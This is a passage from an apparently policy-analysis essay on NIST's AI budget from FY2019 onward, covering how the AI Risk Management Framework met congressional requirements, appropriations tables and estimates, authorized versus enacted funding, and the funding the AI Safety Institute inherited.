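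Under Measure, the company runs the software on 1,000 old applications. The software selects 300 of the 600 men, or 50 percent, and 120 of the 400 women, or 30 percent. The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, well short of the limit. The company also checks whether the selected applicants were better qualified, since equal rates would not make a useless test valid. Under Manage, the company can reject the software, or return it to the supplier and retest it. If the company later adopts a corrected version, it keeps monitoring the results and makes sure someone can switch the software off.

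This is close to the pre-adoption testing the House committee had in mind. It also exposes a weakness, because a company that had set its own limit at 50 percent could have taken the same steps, bought the software and still said it followed the framework.

### How it compares with what Congress ordered

The appropriators had asked for a framework on the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST covered all three, with trustworthiness as the overall goal and both reliability and robustness under the first characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST also ran the open process that the appropriators wanted, though it may have started a month late.

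The National AI Initiative Act set more demanding requirements. NIST followed its ban on requiring particular technology products, and the framework's four functions provide the practices for assessing and reducing risk that Congress wanted. NIST only partly met the requirement for common definitions. It took definitions of terms such as reliability and robustness from international standards but did not settle on a definition of fairness, saying that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and can change with the application. The Act also called for case studies. Version 1.0 has none, but NIST listed them as future work in a roadmap published alongside the framework.

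Version 1.0 came out 25 days after the Act's two-year date, which was hardly a breach given the Act's loose wording. The delay was short for a document that took eighteen months and went through two public drafts.

NIST added a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024. In July 2025, the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

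## What the money added up to, and whether it was enough

By FY2023, NIST had at least $18.5 million more per year for AI than in FY2019, assuming it kept each earlier increase. The House's proposed increases for those years total $35.5 million. The table shows both alongside the STRS total, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | STRS total | House's proposed AI increase | Enacted AI increase |
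|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | 724.5 | none known | none known |
| FY2020 | 754.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| FY2021 | 788.0 | at least 10.0 | at least 6.5 |
| FY2022 | 850.0 | at least 12.5 | none stated; floor of 31.0 in total |
| FY2023 | 953.0 | at least 9.0 | at least 4.0 |

Congress added $8 million in FY2020 and at least $6.5 million in FY2021, so AI funding in FY2021 was at least $14.5 million above FY2019. Ambrose judged the FY2022 floor to be roughly what NIST already had, so the increase over FY2019 stays at $14.5 million for that year. The $4 million for FY2023 brings it to $18.5 million. Over the four years, NIST had about $55.5 million more for AI (8 + 14.5 + 14.5 + 18.5) than if Congress had frozen funding at its FY2019 level.

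Through FY2021, the House proposed increases totaling $14 million, slightly less than Congress enacted, because the final FY2020 increase was double the House's figure. In FY2022 and FY2023, the House proposed increases of at least $21.5 million, and the final laws added $4 million. In its FY2023 report, the House Appropriations Committee had promised "strong funding increases" for AI and quantum research at NIST. The House never proposed the combined $35.5 million as a funding level, because each year it started from what Congress had enacted the year before.

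The STRS column makes NIST's own research look better funded than it was. The Computing Research Association's *FY22 Update* (2022) gives the account's growth that year as 7.9 percent, but without earmarks it was about 3 percent. The FY2023 total, which follows from the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* for FY2024, includes roughly $63 million in earmarks. Without them the account had about $890 million, 23 percent more than in FY2019. (AIP printed $930 million for the account without earmarks or one-time funds, but that seems to include $40 million in one-time disaster money. The lower figure fits AIP's total for the agency.)

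### The missing base

None of this gives NIST's total AI spending, because the starting amount is missing. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Submission to Congress* divides the $754 million STRS account for FY2020 into three lines: $655.8 million for laboratory programmes, $80.9 million for standards coordination and special programmes, and $17.3 million for corporate services. That summary has no separate line for AI and, as Schwarber noted, the document gives no AI total elsewhere.

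NIST's FY2019 AI budget can be roughly estimated from later years. AIP put the FY2022 AI budget at about $34 million. If that was level with FY2021, and NIST had given AI exactly the increases Congress required, the FY2019 figure was about $19.5 million. Starting from the $31 million floor instead gives $16.5 million. If NIST gave AI more than the required minimum in FY2020 or FY2021, the FY2019 figure was lower than these calculations suggest. A reasonable guess is $16 million to $20 million.

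The federal office that coordinates computing research, NITRD, publishes yearly tables of AI research spending by agency, as the National AI Initiative Act requires, but they don't match the other figures well. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, an analysis for government contractors, puts the Commerce Department's AI research in the FY2023 request 48 percent above FY2022 and attributes the rise mainly to a $14 million increase at NIST. If NIST's increase accounted for the entire rise, the whole department had about $29 million for AI research in FY2022. That is less than both AIP's figure for NIST alone and the minimum Congress had set for NIST.

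The definitions probably explain some of this. NITRD separates "core AI", meaning projects mainly about AI, from "AI crosscut", meaning projects mainly about something else that also involve AI. A robotics project at NIST could fit either category. Other Commerce agencies may also have contributed to the increase, which would make the department's FY2022 total somewhat larger than $29 million. The evidence therefore supports only a rough FY2022 total for NIST, in the low $30 millions.

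### What Congress had authorized

The National AI Initiative Act authorized much larger sums than Congress later appropriated. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021), lists $64 million for NIST in FY2021, $70.4 million in FY2022, $77.44 million in FY2023, $85.18 million in FY2024 and $93.7 million in FY2025. The amounts rise 10 percent a year and total $390.7 million.

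NIST received about half of the AI funding Congress authorized for it in FY2022 and FY2023. AIP's figure of $34 million for FY2022 is 48 percent of the authorized amount, and the roughly $38 million that AIP's reading implies for FY2023 is 49 percent. On the lower readings of $31 million and $35 million, the shares are 44 and 45 percent.

NIST's funding has often fallen short of its authorization since 2007, but the AI shortfall was unusually large. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 recommended $1.55 billion for the whole agency in FY2023. According to AIP, NIST received $1.23 billion, or about 79 percent of that amount, excluding earmarks and one-time money. AI work received a much smaller share of its authorized funding.

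The authorized sums also cover the Act's optional activities, however, so the shortfall does not measure unfunded duties. NIST could have met its mandatory duties for less than $77 million a year, though no one has published an estimate of how much less.

Section 10232 of the CHIPS and Science Act covers AI. It is in a subtitle on measurement research that also has sections on biometric testing and cybersecurity. The act authorizes appropriations for NIST in a separate subtitle. For semiconductors, by contrast, Congress provided actual money in the same act. AIP counted $7 billion for NIST to administer in FY2023 alone, more than 180 times NIST's AI budget.

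### Was it too little?

In April 2023 the AI company Anthropic publicly called on Congress to invest more in NIST's AI work. The gap between authorized and appropriated sums supports that view, as do NIST's own requests. NIST asked for $30 million more for AI over FY2022 and FY2023 and got little beyond the $4 million for FY2023. If NIST spent that $4 million in the proportions of its FY2023 request, it would pay for about four of the 16 positions NIST wanted and a quarter of the testbeds and other work.

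NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. By 2022 the agency estimated its backlog of repairs and modernisation at $834 million, and it told Congress that critical failures were "increasing exponentially". Ambrose reported widespread problems with computer networks, electrical systems and water pipes, including a leak in Maryland that was losing tens of thousands of gallons a day. According to Schwarber, NIST had considered $115 million to $144 million a year prudent for repairs. Congress provided $80 million for the whole construction account in FY2021, $80 million excluding earmarks in FY2022, and $130 million in FY2023.

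NIST's facility failures are limited evidence about whether its AI funding was enough. Construction has its own account, so a larger minimum for AI in the STRS account would not have paid for repairs. AI researchers depend on working networks and power, but there is no figure for how much AI work NIST lost to the failures.

NIST's AI funding reflected Congress's priorities as well as a tight budget, since Congress found plenty of money for other things in NIST's budget. Ambrose counted $163 million in earmarks for FY2022, more than five times the AI floor. One gave Fort Hays State University in Kansas $17 million to renovate its library, more than Congress had added to NIST's yearly AI funding since FY2019. In FY2023 the largest earmark, $45 million for a computing facility for water research at the University of Alabama, exceeded NIST's entire AI budget. Cancelling either project, however,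 would not automatically have sent the money to AI.

AI funding still grew faster than funding for most of NIST's other work. If the estimates above are right, it about doubled between FY2019 and FY2023, while STRS without earmarks grew by 23 percent. Some of that growth came at the expense of other work. NIST estimated that it would need $26.2 million more in FY2021 to cover higher pay and other rising costs in STRS. The account grew by $34 million, which left $7.8 million. But Congress required $13 million in new spending on AI and quantum science combined, so NIST had to find the difference elsewhere in its laboratories or absorb some of the higher costs.

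Congress raised the minimum for quantum science from $46.5 million in FY2021 to $49 million in FY2022 and $54 million in FY2023, a total increase of $7.5 million. The increases it required for AI over those two years came to $4 million, about half as much.

NIST published the risk framework nearly on time, without a large funding increase in the year it did most of the drafting. However, it left out the case studies and was slow to finish the AI career path. It is hard to say whether more money would have helped with either.

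NIST might have struggled to spend a much larger budget quickly. Its FY2021 submission shows 2,557 STRS positions in FY2019 but work equal to that of only 2,377 full-time staff, a gap of 7 percent. The account also carried $17 million in unspent money into FY2020. A long government shutdown that winter may have slowed both hiring and spending, so FY2019 could be unusually unrepresentative.

I would not push the hiring argument too far in any case, since the AI requests involved so few people.

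Sixteen positions are less than 1 percent of the STRS workforce. The request came to nearly $1 million per position, so most of the money was presumably for equipment, contracts and other non-salary costs.

The claim that NIST's AI work was underfunded is better supported for testing than for guidance. Writing a voluntary framework mostly takes staff time, workshops and review of public comments, and NIST did this within its existing budget. Regularly testing many AI systems on the same tasks takes facilities and technical staff, and Congress declined to fund most of that part of the FY2023 request.

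### What the AI Safety Institute inherited

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and Harold Rogers of Kentucky took over the CJS subcommittee. The subcommittee approved its FY2024 bill on 14 July 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The bill would have cut total NIST funding by $150.3 million but raised STRS by $66.9 million to $1,019.9 million, $25 million more than the President had requested. Earmarks would have taken $118.5 million of the STRS money, leaving about $901 million for NIST's own programmes, only about 1 percent more than in FY2023.

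The House Appropriations Committee praised NIST for completing the risk framework and encouraged it to keep working on ways to assess whether AI systems are trustworthy. It also directed NIST to test technologies that verify or estimate a person's age, but did not name a sum for this work. It recommended "no less than $15,000,000" for AI research and measurement as a whole.

The Federation of American Scientists described this as a $15 million increase, but the committee's wording literally sets a minimum for the total. That minimum was less than half the FY2022 floor, so NIST could have met it while cutting its AI budget by more than half. The committee may have meant an increase, since it wrote that it wanted the United States to lead in AI. The Senate committee's bill had $68 million more for NIST's laboratories and research, and directed NIST to continue the work on AI standards and the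 framework.

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, before Congress had settled either proposal. The final FY2024 law, from March 2024, allowed up to $10 million for the institute but guaranteed no minimum. The institute started with a finished framework to build on, within an AI programme of about $38 million a year.

For FY2025, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $45 million less for NIST as a whole than in FY2024, but again proposed more for STRS. In early December 2026, Congress had not yet settled FY2027 funding for the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and faced a deadline of 11 December.
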